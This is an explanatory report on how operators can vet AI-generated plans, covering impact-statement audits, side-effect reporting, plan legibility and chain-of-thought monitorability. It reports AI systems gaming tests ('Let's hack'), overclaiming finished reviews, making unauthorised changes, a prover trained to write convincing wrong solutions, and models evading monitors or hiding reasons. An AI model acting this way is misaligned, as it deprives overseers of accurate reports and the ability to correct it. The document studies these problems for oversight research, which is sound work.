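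Checklists give reviewers the benefit of other people's past surprises. If an agency had added "test the sediment for poisons" to its list after Tacoma, its next dredging team wouldn't have needed to think of it. Existing knowledge also helped at Olympic Dam, a mine in South Australia, where the planners' preliminary wildlife survey proved of little value but their literature review was essential. According to *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*, ten years of monitoring showed that the impact statement had confirmed or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded there. The mammal predictions were less accurate. This is good evidence that existing knowledge can help people list what lives at a site, but it doesn't show that they can predict how a mine will affect that wildlife.

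A checklist can only include what someone has already learned to worry about. Like the pruned fault tree, it may also make the reviewer feel finished once she has ticked every box. One modest precaution is to leave some review time for questions that aren't on the list.

Outsiders may know something the planners don't, but this helps only if the planners listen. During the review of one Corps plan, a commenter from the Environmental Protection Agency predicted a consequence that Culhane later classed as badly understated. The Corps flatly denied that it would happen, but it did.

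Giving the outsider a veto would fix that but create a different problem. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, analyse a mathematical model in which an agency proposes a rule and an overseer, such as a court, can only accept or reject it. The agency can improve the rule through work the overseer sees, such as a detailed written record, and through work it can't see, such as informal analysis. The overseer can't measure the rule's quality directly and has to infer it from the visible work.

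A simple example, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows what follows. Let the quality of a rule be √v + √h, where v is visible effort and h is hidden effort, and let each unit of effort cost the agency as much as a quarter of a unit of quality is worth to it. Left alone, the agency maximises

√v + √h − (v + h)/4

and chooses 4 units of each kind of effort, which gives a quality of 4. Now suppose the overseer rejects anything below 6. Since it can't see h, it can't reward the agency for raising it, so h stays at 4. The agency has to raise v to 16 to reach the required quality, for a total effort of 20. With 9 units of each, it could have reached the same quality for 18.

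In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an overseer's veto improves the agency's rule, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into what it can't. The agency has no incentive to hide its work, because being able to show more of it would help get the rule approved. They therefore expect more from better-qualified overseers and easier disclosure than from forcing agencies to disclose. The model assumes that both sides count the same things as improvements, even if they disagree about whether a rule is worth having, so its results are less reassuring for an agency whose main goals the overseer would reject.

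The remaining remedy is to carry out part of the plan and observe the results. When the Corps blasted rock near Boston, it promised to keep ground vibration at the nearest building on shore below 0.5 inches per second, because there were petroleum tanks nearby. A contractor measured every blast over 36 days. Only three readings exceeded 0.23, and one of those reached 0.53, about the same as the contractor recorded for a small child jumping on a carpeted floor. The crew didn't have to predict the vibration perfectly, because it could measure one blast before setting off the next.

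A trial works when harm appears quickly, where someone is measuring, and at a scale people can tolerate. A one-year trial may make a plan look better than it is. For example, a new well can end a drought in its first year and exhaust the groundwater by its tenth. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built such delayed effects into the simulated town and region he asked people to govern. A trial can also do some of the damage itself. The Spanish planners would have learned more about each location by putting up a few turbines first than they did by counting birds, but the evidence would have been vultures killed by the turbines.

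### Familiar effects and other people's decisions

The successful forecasts in these audits tend to concern physical effects that specialists have seen many times. Before the Corps finished a dam at Paint Creek in Ohio, it predicted that the reservoir would separate into layers in warm months and the deep water would lose oxygen. Culhane rated the forecast close after checking it against roughly monthly measurements from 1975 onward. The upper layer was usually about 10 feet deep, at the shallow end of the predicted 10 to 20. Layering and oxygen loss are common problems in warm reservoirs, so a competent engineer would know to look for them.

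By contrast, the failures at the Boston channel and the Virginia firing range depended on what other people did. A power company closed its station, and some military police shot badly. Studying the channel or the houses, however thoroughly, would not have revealed either. Economic forecasts, which often depend on other people's decisions, scored an average of 2.51 on Culhane's four-point scale of accuracy, compared with 3.00 for social forecasts and about 2.8 for physical and biological ones. The gap is small relative to the variation between individual forecasts, so it only weakly supports the pattern.

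Missing benefits matter as much as unexpected harms, because officials often approve damage in return for jobs or savings. In *Years late and millions short*, an audit of coal mines in British Columbia, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) point out that predictions of economic benefit influence which projects go ahead, yet officials rarely check them afterward. A reviewer who predicts the damage perfectly has still accepted it for nothing if the benefit never arrives.

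Forecasts about controversial impacts did worst in Culhane's audit, with an average of 2.29. One explanation is that people argue most about effects that are hard to predict. If so, disagreement among reviewers is evidence that an effect is hard to predict, and an operator shouldn't treat it as an obstacle to approval.

Promises to prevent harm scored highest, averaging 3.28. But that score largely reflects whether agencies did what they had promised, and a measure can be carried out without working. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) found that damage to water was common at US mines and that failed mitigation was the most frequent cause. The researchers reviewed impact statements for 70 large mines and compared predictions with actual water quality at 24 of them (*Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine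 Sites*).

Earthworks, the environmental campaign group that published the research, went further in its summary, *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines*, saying that problems were worse than predicted at the vast majority of mines. Earthworks has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about mitigation has support elsewhere. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* reports that assessors in several countries often described protective measures as effective without a transparent justification. A reviewer who checks only whether a plan includes a safeguard will therefore miss many cases where the safeguard doesn't work.

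The same study found that few assessors seriously considered how different impacts might interact, and that few mining assessments covered a long enough period to be adequately cautious about water. Audits can also cover too short a period. Culhane chose mostly projects that would give him about five years of results, which is long enough to see whether a reservoir loses its oxygen. But five years after Davis's surveyors finished their work, the railroad was still incomplete, so an auditor would have found that it had not harmed the bison.

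## Which consequences the AI reports to the operator

Suppose an AI had planned Davis's railroad and correctly forecast everything that would follow. The forecast would have included the near-extinction of the bison, but also the price of a hotel room in Omaha in 1880 and the path of every dust particle the digging raised. Nobody could have read all of it, so the AI would have had to choose a few pages to show the operator. If it had left out the bison, the operator could have approved the railroad without learning of their near-extinction, even though the AI had forecast it.

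An AI told to report only the relevant consequences still needs some guide to what people care about, or a workable substitute for one, to decide what to leave out. The bison and the dust are both physical changes, but the bison are more relevant because people care more about them.

### The step that Karnofsky called "report"

Karnofsky's program finished by reporting the best action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objected that the program relied on four "magical" components, meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. One works out what the user wants, another predicts what each action would cause, and a third, the planner, finds a good action without trying every possible one. For a Rubik's Cube, finding a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves took about thirty years of research. The fourth component explains the result to the user.

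Showing a user what would happen takes more than displaying text, which is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky restated the task in terms closer to what a programmer would have to write. The AI must model both the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Accuracy alone is a poor target, since a user could learn thousands of true facts about dust. Yudkowsky's wording refers to the user's beliefs about "relevant consequences", so the AI still needs a way to tell which consequences are relevant. A separate danger is that an AI that picks explanations for their effect on the user might pick misleading ones.

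A simple rule shows where the difficulty lies. Let p be the probability of a consequence, h the harm it would do, and c the cost of making the operator read one more line. The AI should include the consequence if

p × h > c

The AI's forecasts supply p, and a designer can estimate c from how long people take to read. But h depends on how much people would mind a consequence, and for most consequences nobody has written that down.

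Programmers can sometimes just pick a value for h. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to predict which other programs a change would break. Under their decision rule, the agent updates a program in advance if its probability of breaking exceeds the penalty for updating it divided by the penalty for leaving it broken. In their main test, these penalties were 0.05 and 0.25, so the threshold would be 20%. The rule is easy to apply because every broken program carries the same penalty. A railroad planner would need separate figures for the bison and for each other thing the railroad might damage.

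### Reporting every large effect

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* suggests that an AI choose which changes to report by their size instead of their harm, as in low-impact planning, because size may be much simpler to identify. An AI that checked all big changes with the user would also check the big harmful ones.

Suppose someone asks for a full cauldron, and the AI plans to fill it with a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood inhabited areas. The AI would report the flood because it is large, even if nobody had taught it that floods are bad and the operator had never thought of them. Choosing what to report by size is a very good method for sudden, large-scale disasters, such as the gas explosion in the burning building.

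To report only the largest consequences of a plan, an AI needs a measure of size. If it measures mass, moving a thousand tonnes of gravel across a quarry is a far bigger change than spilling a few grams of nerve agent. A measure that ranked the nerve agent first would have to count something like deaths, which its designer would have chosen because deaths matter to people. A report based only on physical size would omit small changes that do harm, such as the deletion of one patient's allergy record.

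The AI could also omit many small effects that add up. A hospital plan might slow 50,000 ambulance journeys a year by a few seconds, raising each patient's risk of death by 1 in 5,000. The added risk on any one journey would be too small to report, but the plan would kill about ten people a year. The AI could catch this by reporting totals, but it could total the effects in millions of ways, such as by street or by shoe size, so it would need a reason to total the deaths.

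Arbital lists stranger failures for an AI that tries to keep its impact low. It might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices what it did. It might also cancel out the benefits of its task, such as by curing a patient and then making sure he dies on the day the disease would have killed him. These failures come from penalising impact, so they don't directly apply to an AI that chooses a plan first and lists the large effects afterward. They could return if operators usually refused plans with long lists and the AI learned from the refusals.

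Current models would also have difficulty identifying which effects are large. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds with many agents. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than they would have by always predicting no effect. They tended to predict too much change. Such a model would probably report many large changes that never happen, and an operator who read enough false warnings might start to skip them.

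Christiano doubted that designers should define impact by hand. He wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects and the AI to learn from those rejections. He thought it was an empirical question which of Yudkowsky's problems would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that the evidence might come too late, because an AI could learn the concept perfectly in simple tests that resembled its training and still fail on the first plan that mattered. Under Christiano's approach, designers don't have to choose between tonnes and deaths as measures of impact in advance, but past rejections, like past approvals, are a poor guide to consequences nobody anticipated.

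### Reporting what would surprise the operator

An operator who approves a new bridge knows that construction will close the road, but not that the detour will delay the local fire engines. Arbital's Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy includes, at a higher level, an AI that models what people believe and reports where its own forecast differs from what they expect. This AI would mention the fire engines and leave out the closed road. It could also report a small effect, such as the deleted allergy record, if the operator would not have expected it.

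*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) expresses a related idea mathematically. The AI and the person each have a model of the task, which contains a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before it, and effects. The AI's model is R and the person's model is H. The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinite if it doesn't. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

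The AI's plan is the cheapest one in its own model, so C(π, R) = C\*(R). In the person's model, the same plan may look wasteful or impossible. An explanation tells her some of the differences between the models, which turns H into an updated model H′. The explanation is complete if

C(π, H′) = C\*(H′)

which means that she can no longer find a cheaper plan. The shortest explanation that achieves this is the minimally complete explanation.

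In one example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. In the robot's model, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person knows none of these facts, so tucking the arm looks pointless to her. Telling her only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan the most efficient one she can find.

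That explanation can fail if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. The plan will then seem to be missing a step, because she still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a monotonic explanation, which remains valid whatever else she learns from the robot's model. For Fetch, it consists of the torso requirement and the fact that tucking lowers the torso.

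These explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In two of the three types of planning problem tested, the models differed in ten ways and a minimally complete explanation needed only one to three facts. In the third type, it needed four or five facts out of five. Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. In one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

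The main weakness for vetting is that a complete explanation can still omit consequences that matter to the operator. Suppose someone has left a cup of coffee on Fetch's base, and the robot's model predicts that tucking the arm will knock it off, but the operator doesn't know this. The coffee affects neither the goal nor the cost of any action, so the plan has the lowest cost with or without this prediction. Both kinds of explanation therefore omit it. The operator will agree that the plan is the best way to move a block and will learn about the spill only when it happens.

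Chakraborti and colleagues consider it useful to leave things out, noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. Omitting details makes sense if the person wants to know why the AI chose a plan, but an operator also needs to know what else the plan will do. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the approach, still defines an explanation as an update that makes the AI's plan optimal in the person's model.

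Under a different definition of reconciliation, the AI would report what happens to the coffee. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes reconciliation as getting the person and the AI to agree on some property of a decision, which need not be the plan's optimality. For vetting, the natural choice is the outcome. The AI would run the plan in both the person's model and the robot's, then report every difference between the two final situations. Here, it would report that the cup ends up on the floor in the robot's model but is still on the base in the person's.

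This works because, in planning models of this kind, an action changes only what its description lists, so anything the person never thought about counts as something she expects to stay the same. But a railroad changes millions of things she never thought about, so a report of every difference would be almost as long as the full forecast. The AI would have to shorten the report, and the survey notes that people value some explanations more than others that are equally good in theory.

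The AI also has to know what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does, although they acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn this. Wrongly assuming that she knows something is usually worse than wrongly assuming that she doesn't. If the AI wrongly thinks she doesn't know about a road closure, she reads one unnecessary line. If it wrongly thinks she knows that a ward due to close contains the hospital's only dialysis machine, it doesn't mention the machine and she may approve closing the ward. When the AI is unsure whether she knows something, it should usually tell her.

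### Asking which features may change

An AI can also ask the operator what it is allowed to change before it settles on a plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the features. The AI knows it may change the free ones, knows it must not change the locked ones, and doesn't know about the rest.
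2. Treat every unknown feature as locked, and find the best plan that changes only free features.
3. Find the best plan for each combination of unknown features that the user might lock. An unknown feature is worth asking about only if at least one of these plans would change it.
4. If the user will answer questions about only k features, choose the k features with the smallest worst-case regret.
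5. Plan again using the answers, and leave everything still unknown alone.

Regret is how much worse the AI does than it would have done by asking about other features. Let F be the set of unknown features that the user would in fact allow the AI to change, and let u(q, F) be the value of the best plan the AI could safely follow after asking about the features in q. The worst-case regret of q is the largest value of

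u(q′, F) − u(q, F)

over every alternative q′ and every possible F.

For example, suppose a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. It can cross the hall in 1 minute over the carpet, or in 2 minutes along the wall if it moves a vase. It can also go around the outside of the house in 12 minutes. From the far side of the hall, the switch is 1 minute away through a closed door, or 2 minutes away through a passage that is always open. The robot is allowed to change its own position and the switch, but it doesn't know whether its owner would mind a dirty carpet, a moved vase or an open door.

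If the carpet, door and vase are all locked, the robot has to go outside and use the passage, which takes 14 minutes. If none are locked, it crosses the carpet and opens the door, which takes 2 minutes. If only the carpet is locked, the best route involves the vase and the door and takes 3 minutes, so the vase is also worth asking about. Locking only the vase requires no new calculation, because the fastest route doesn't involve it. If the house also had a window that none of the best plans would open, the robot would never ask about it.

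Suppose the owner will answer questions about two features. The obvious choice is the carpet and the door, since the fastest route changes both.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Its time | Time after asking about the best other pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Carpet locked, vase and door free | 13 min | 3 min | 10 min |
| Vase and door | Vase locked, carpet and door free | 13 min | 2 min | 11 min |
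| Carpet and vase | All three free | 3 min | 2 min | 1 min |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the vase, because a locked door delays it by only a minute, while having no permitted way across the hall delays it by at least ten. Slides by Zhang and colleagues contain a similar example with three carpets, in which a method that starts from the fastest route makes the worse choice. If the owner protects the carpet but lets the robot move the vase, it moves the vase, uses the passage and arrives in 4 minutes. It doesn't touch the door, because it has no permission to.

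The robot chooses its questions by how much time a permission could save and ignores how upset the operator might be. This is safe for the features on its list, since it never changes one without permission unless it already knows the change is allowed. The operator doesn't have to anticipate that the plan will dirty the carpet, because the robot will either ask her about it or keep the carpet clean. For listed features, this protects her better than a report would, since failing to ask wastes time but doesn't cause harm.

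The weak point is the AI's list of consequences, which may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues assume that the AI has a complete model of its surroundings and lacks only knowledge of what the user permits. They mention a cat that escapes when a robot leaves a door open. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the robot can ask only about the door, and an owner who is thinking about draughts may say yes. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it because its model doesn't include that effect. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) calls it practically impossible to identify all such effects when designing a system. It proposes that people instead change the surroundings so that the robot can do the same thing without damaging the rug, but this still requires someone to notice that the rug is in danger.

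Separate questions can also miss combined effects. For example, an owner might let a robot leave any one of ten windows open in January, but not all ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that permissions can depend on each other, but accounting for this can greatly increase how many plans the AI has to calculate.

The list can also be too long. Almost any railroad changes something on a detailed list, so if every unknown feature is locked, there may be no plan left. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find a safe plan with as few questions as possible, or prove that none exists. An operator whose railroad crosses a continent could still face many questions.

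### Whether language models predict and disclose side effects

An AI can't report or ask about an effect it fails to predict, whichever of these methods it uses. Prediction is easy to test in software because researchers can make a change and see exactly what breaks. Su and colleagues did this with changes that passed all the edited program's tests, so any damage appeared elsewhere.

Training the agent on the results of earlier changes raised the share of affected components it named from 44% to 59% in artificial systems and from 28% to 50% in real software libraries. It still missed half of the affected components in real libraries. The model had only 3 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

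Failures that spread through connections missing from the dependency map were especially hard to predict. On a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms, the trained predictor scored 0.198 out of 1 for these failures in real libraries, compared with 0.137 for the map alone. Su and colleagues also found that checking every component could work better than prediction when checks required few resources.

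*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports better figures for an easier task, predicting what a computer will do after the agent's next action. Training raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%. A plan has many steps, though. If the errors were independent, which they probably aren't, an agent with 78.3% accuracy would correctly predict all the steps of a ten-step plan only about 9% of the time.

Some researchers have the model look specifically for harm. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) proposes searching the events that could follow a piece of advice for harm to the wider society, much as a chess program searches through possible moves. It also introduces prompts that test whether models detect harms that aren't immediately obvious. Its motivating example is the US Medicare drug programme of 2006, which aimed to make medicines affordable for older people but created barriers for those on low incomes. Such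 a search should find some consequences that would be easy to miss in a plain forecast, but only if the model recognises them as bad.

Even when an agent has the information, it may not pass it on in time. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, studied simulated customer service, with a language model playing the customer. In one case, the customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the system could cancel only the whole order. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer kept the order. Another version, which had to write private notes before each step, only asked the customer to confirm the cancellation and the reason for it. The customer confirmed without knowing that the other items would be cancelled too.

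Across five models released in 2024 and 2025, requiring agents to think more in private did not reliably make them tell customers more. In failed conversations, agents most often left out a correction of a customer's misunderstanding or a rule that limited what the customer could do. When Li and colleagues inserted the missing information just before the customer's decision, the agent's next change to the records was more often correct than when they inserted control text. Prompting agents to disclose such information also improved their overall performance, so at least some of these omissions are easy to fix.

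Newer agents have similar problems. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) covers requests that could apply to more than one record. In one of the tests with actions that could be undone, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of the runs in which they acted. With a cancellation that couldn't be undone, one model mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through, which was too late for vetting.

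Agents' reports on finished work are unreliable too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. So an agent that tells its operator it found no harmful side effects may not have finished looking for them.

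Software can catch some of this without relying on the agent's account. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and used the log of each agent's actions to find changes the user hadn't authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, even though the agents had instructions to ask about ambiguous requests. An operator could use a similar log to check an agent's report on work it has already done, but a plan awaiting approval has no log yet.

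## Making a plan readable to the person who must approve it

An operator with no log to check has only the plan and the AI's account of it. How much she can learn from them depends on plan legibility, which is how well a reviewer can follow what a plan does and why it should work. Arbital lists "plan transparency" among the open problems of task-directed AGI but doesn't explain what it would require. At a minimum, the reviewer must be able to follow the steps, see a reason for each, and get a level of detail that suits her. The account must also match what produced the plan.

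A plan can be easy to understand without revealing why the AI chose it. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten the six-week wait at its diabetes clinic. The AI proposes moving the clinic to a building across town and explains, on a single page, that the new building has two more consulting rooms and free parking. The explanation is clear and accurate. But the plan scored best in the AI's search because no bus goes to the new building. The AI forecast that a quarter of the patients would stop coming, which would shorten the wait for everyone else. The manager would refuse the plan if she knew this, but the page doesn't mention it.

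She could still catch the problem by asking how much of the improvement the stated reasons explain. If two extra rooms would cut the wait by one week and the AI forecasts a cut of four, something else must account for the other three. This question is useful for any plan, but only if the AI gives figures and the manager can estimate the effect of the stated changes, such as how much two rooms would shorten the wait.

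### Training a model to write solutions people can check

The main attempt to train for legibility used school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted a model's solutions as legible if people accepted the correct ones and rejected wrong ones that looked similar. Accepting a wrong solution corresponds to an operator approving a plan that should have been rejected.

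Researchers first trained a language model with rewards only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged reliably when the solutions came from the model before training, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

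To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game. A "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, and a "sneaky" prover tries to write wrong solutions that convince it. The provers are one model with two different prompts. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct, and it stands in for a human reader. Each round of training has two stages:

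1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against that verifier, and its solutions become training material for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. A solution that scores d points above the average earns the following:

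| Prover's role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +d | −d |
| Sneaky | −d | +d |

Any other solution earns −1, even if it is correct. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, averaging 1, and only the top-scoring solution is wrong. The helpful prover earns −2 for that solution and +1 for the next, while the sneaky prover earns +2 and −1. Both earn −1 for each of the other two, so a solution's correctness affects the reward only if the solution is convincing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the prover developed a different style in each role, which let the verifier tell the roles apart without finding mistakes.

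Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was much more accurate than the original model, and its solutions were just as legible. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. For an operator, the tax would mean accepting a somewhat worse plan because she could check it.

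The tax may be smaller than it looks, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn its work into a readable proof. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly suggests training a model to translate reasoning that people can no longer read. Translation should work well for proofs, which a reader can check without knowing where they came from. But a manager reading a translation of the clinic plan would have to trust the translator to mention the buses.

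The game also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones were mostly sound. In one example, the only mistake was in turning the word problem into an equation. The contractors still judged most sneaky solutions correctly, but they did worse as training continued, according to a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be flawed.

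The size of the verifier mattered too. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Solutions were hard to follow when it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, and also when the two had equal power. The provers were weak in the first case and strong in the second. Poor tuning may explain these failures. If it doesn't, this training can fail when the verifier is much weaker than the prover, so it might not help people review the plans of a vastly more capable AI.

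Going from school mathematics to plans is a large step, because the game needs problems with known answers and nobody has one for how to reorganise a hospital. Kirchner and colleagues also deliberately ignore how the prover reached its solution. They argue that when the stakes are high, correctness matters more than an account of that process, which they call "explainability". They are right about proofs, but the clinic plan would count as correct simply because it shortens the wait.

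### Written reasoning as a record of the plan's origins

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could show an operator where a plan came from. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the part that depends on the written reasoning.

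*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, explains why a model's written reasoning may be more candid than its explanations. Training rewards a model's final answers for looking helpful and harmless. It usually rewards the reasoning only for leading to a good answer, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to leave out of its answers. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

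Korbak and colleagues give two causes of this openness, necessity and habit. The necessity comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Each time the model writes a piece of text, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as text the model has written, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through written text. Models also often write down reasoning that they could have done without writing, but this habit is less dependable because training or a change of instructions could remove it.

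A model must write out some of its reasoning to do a hard task, but the text could still leave out the part an operator most needs to see. Models could in principle also use words with private meanings, although they learn from human writing and so far mostly use words as people do.

Korbak and colleagues also warned that developers could lose this openness in several ways. Longer training on results alone might let the model's written reasoning drift from readable English. Rewarding that reasoning for being short or inoffensive might make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer. Even rewarding good-looking answers could affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New designs might also let models reason at length without writing anything.

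OpenAI has since accidentally rewarded the text itself by grading some models' reasoning during training. It concluded that this probably did not substantially affect monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

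### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's reasoning is faithful if the reasons it writes are the ones that determine its answer. One way to test this is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably reached its answer in some other way.

Korbak and colleagues cite several studies showing that written reasoning is an incomplete account of how models reach their answers. They also point out that these studies typically use simple questions and don't separate reasoning a model needs to write out from reasoning it only tends to write out. A model that doesn't use its written reasoning on an easy question may still depend on it for a hard one, so these studies are weaker evidence about complicated plans than they might seem.

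*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, takes a more practical approach. It examines whether someone reading a model's reasoning can work out what influenced the model or what it did. In one kind of test, researchers change something in the model's input and check whether the effect is visible in the reasoning. For the clinic, they could add a bus route to the hospital's data. If the AI then stopped recommending the move, the lack of a bus route must have been one of its real reasons, and a faithful account would have mentioned it.

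Researchers score the reader by multiplying the share of true cases she detects by the share of false ones she dismisses. If she detects 80% of the cases where the missing bus mattered and dismisses 90% of those where it didn't, she scores 0.72. If she suspects the bus every time, she scores 0. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

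An operator could run the bus test herself, without reading any reasoning, by changing a fact and asking for a new plan. This is a good way to test a suspicion, but she would have to think of the buses first, and then she could simply ask how patients would get there.

Developers also need a test they can repeat often. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a general-purpose language model grade the text separately for legibility and for coverage (roughly, how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). The clinic's single page would score well for legibility but poorly for coverage, because two extra rooms don't explain a four-week improvement.

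### Monitorability in late 2026

Evidence from early 2026 was fairly reassuring because it suggested that models would have trouble tidying their reasoning for a reviewer. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, based on a study that gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", flagged that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

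GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

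OpenAI added that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which the model was told to do so, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both are good reasons not to assume that Astra hides its plans in ordinary use. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's technical account of its safety testing, as reporting the decrease on the standard evaluations too.

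Astra's design also raised concern because it reportedly uses a "looped" Transformer, which sends information through some of its layers repeatedly before producing any text. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning.

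In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI also found that models which predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. The March study had found that a common form of reinforcement learning made models much worse at this, so developers can't count on training to keep models bad at it. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

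AISI reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. These times are estimates of difficulty, and planning a clinic isn't a mathematics problem. But a person would need much less than 40 minutes to think of the missing bus, so an AI like Astra may not need to write that thought down.

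Training might reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which had become less monitorable for a different reason. This is encouraging, particularly because the method doesn't train the model against a monitor, which could teach it to hide things. However, reasoning can be informative about a plan without containing the real reason for it. If an AI recommends moving a clinic because of the buses, reasoning that contains only "The clinic should move across town" predicts the recommendation perfectly but omits the reason.

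### Harmful steps and harmful results

A readable plan helps most when the harm is in a step that anyone would reject if they read it, such as turning away the patients who take longest to treat.

Written reasoning can also reveal a harm that the plan depends on. The clinic's queue shrinks because patients stop coming, so an AI that has to write out why the move works will probably mention those patients. But the argument from necessity covers only reasoning that the AI needs to choose its plan, and the AI doesn't need to think about a side effect that doesn't change the score.

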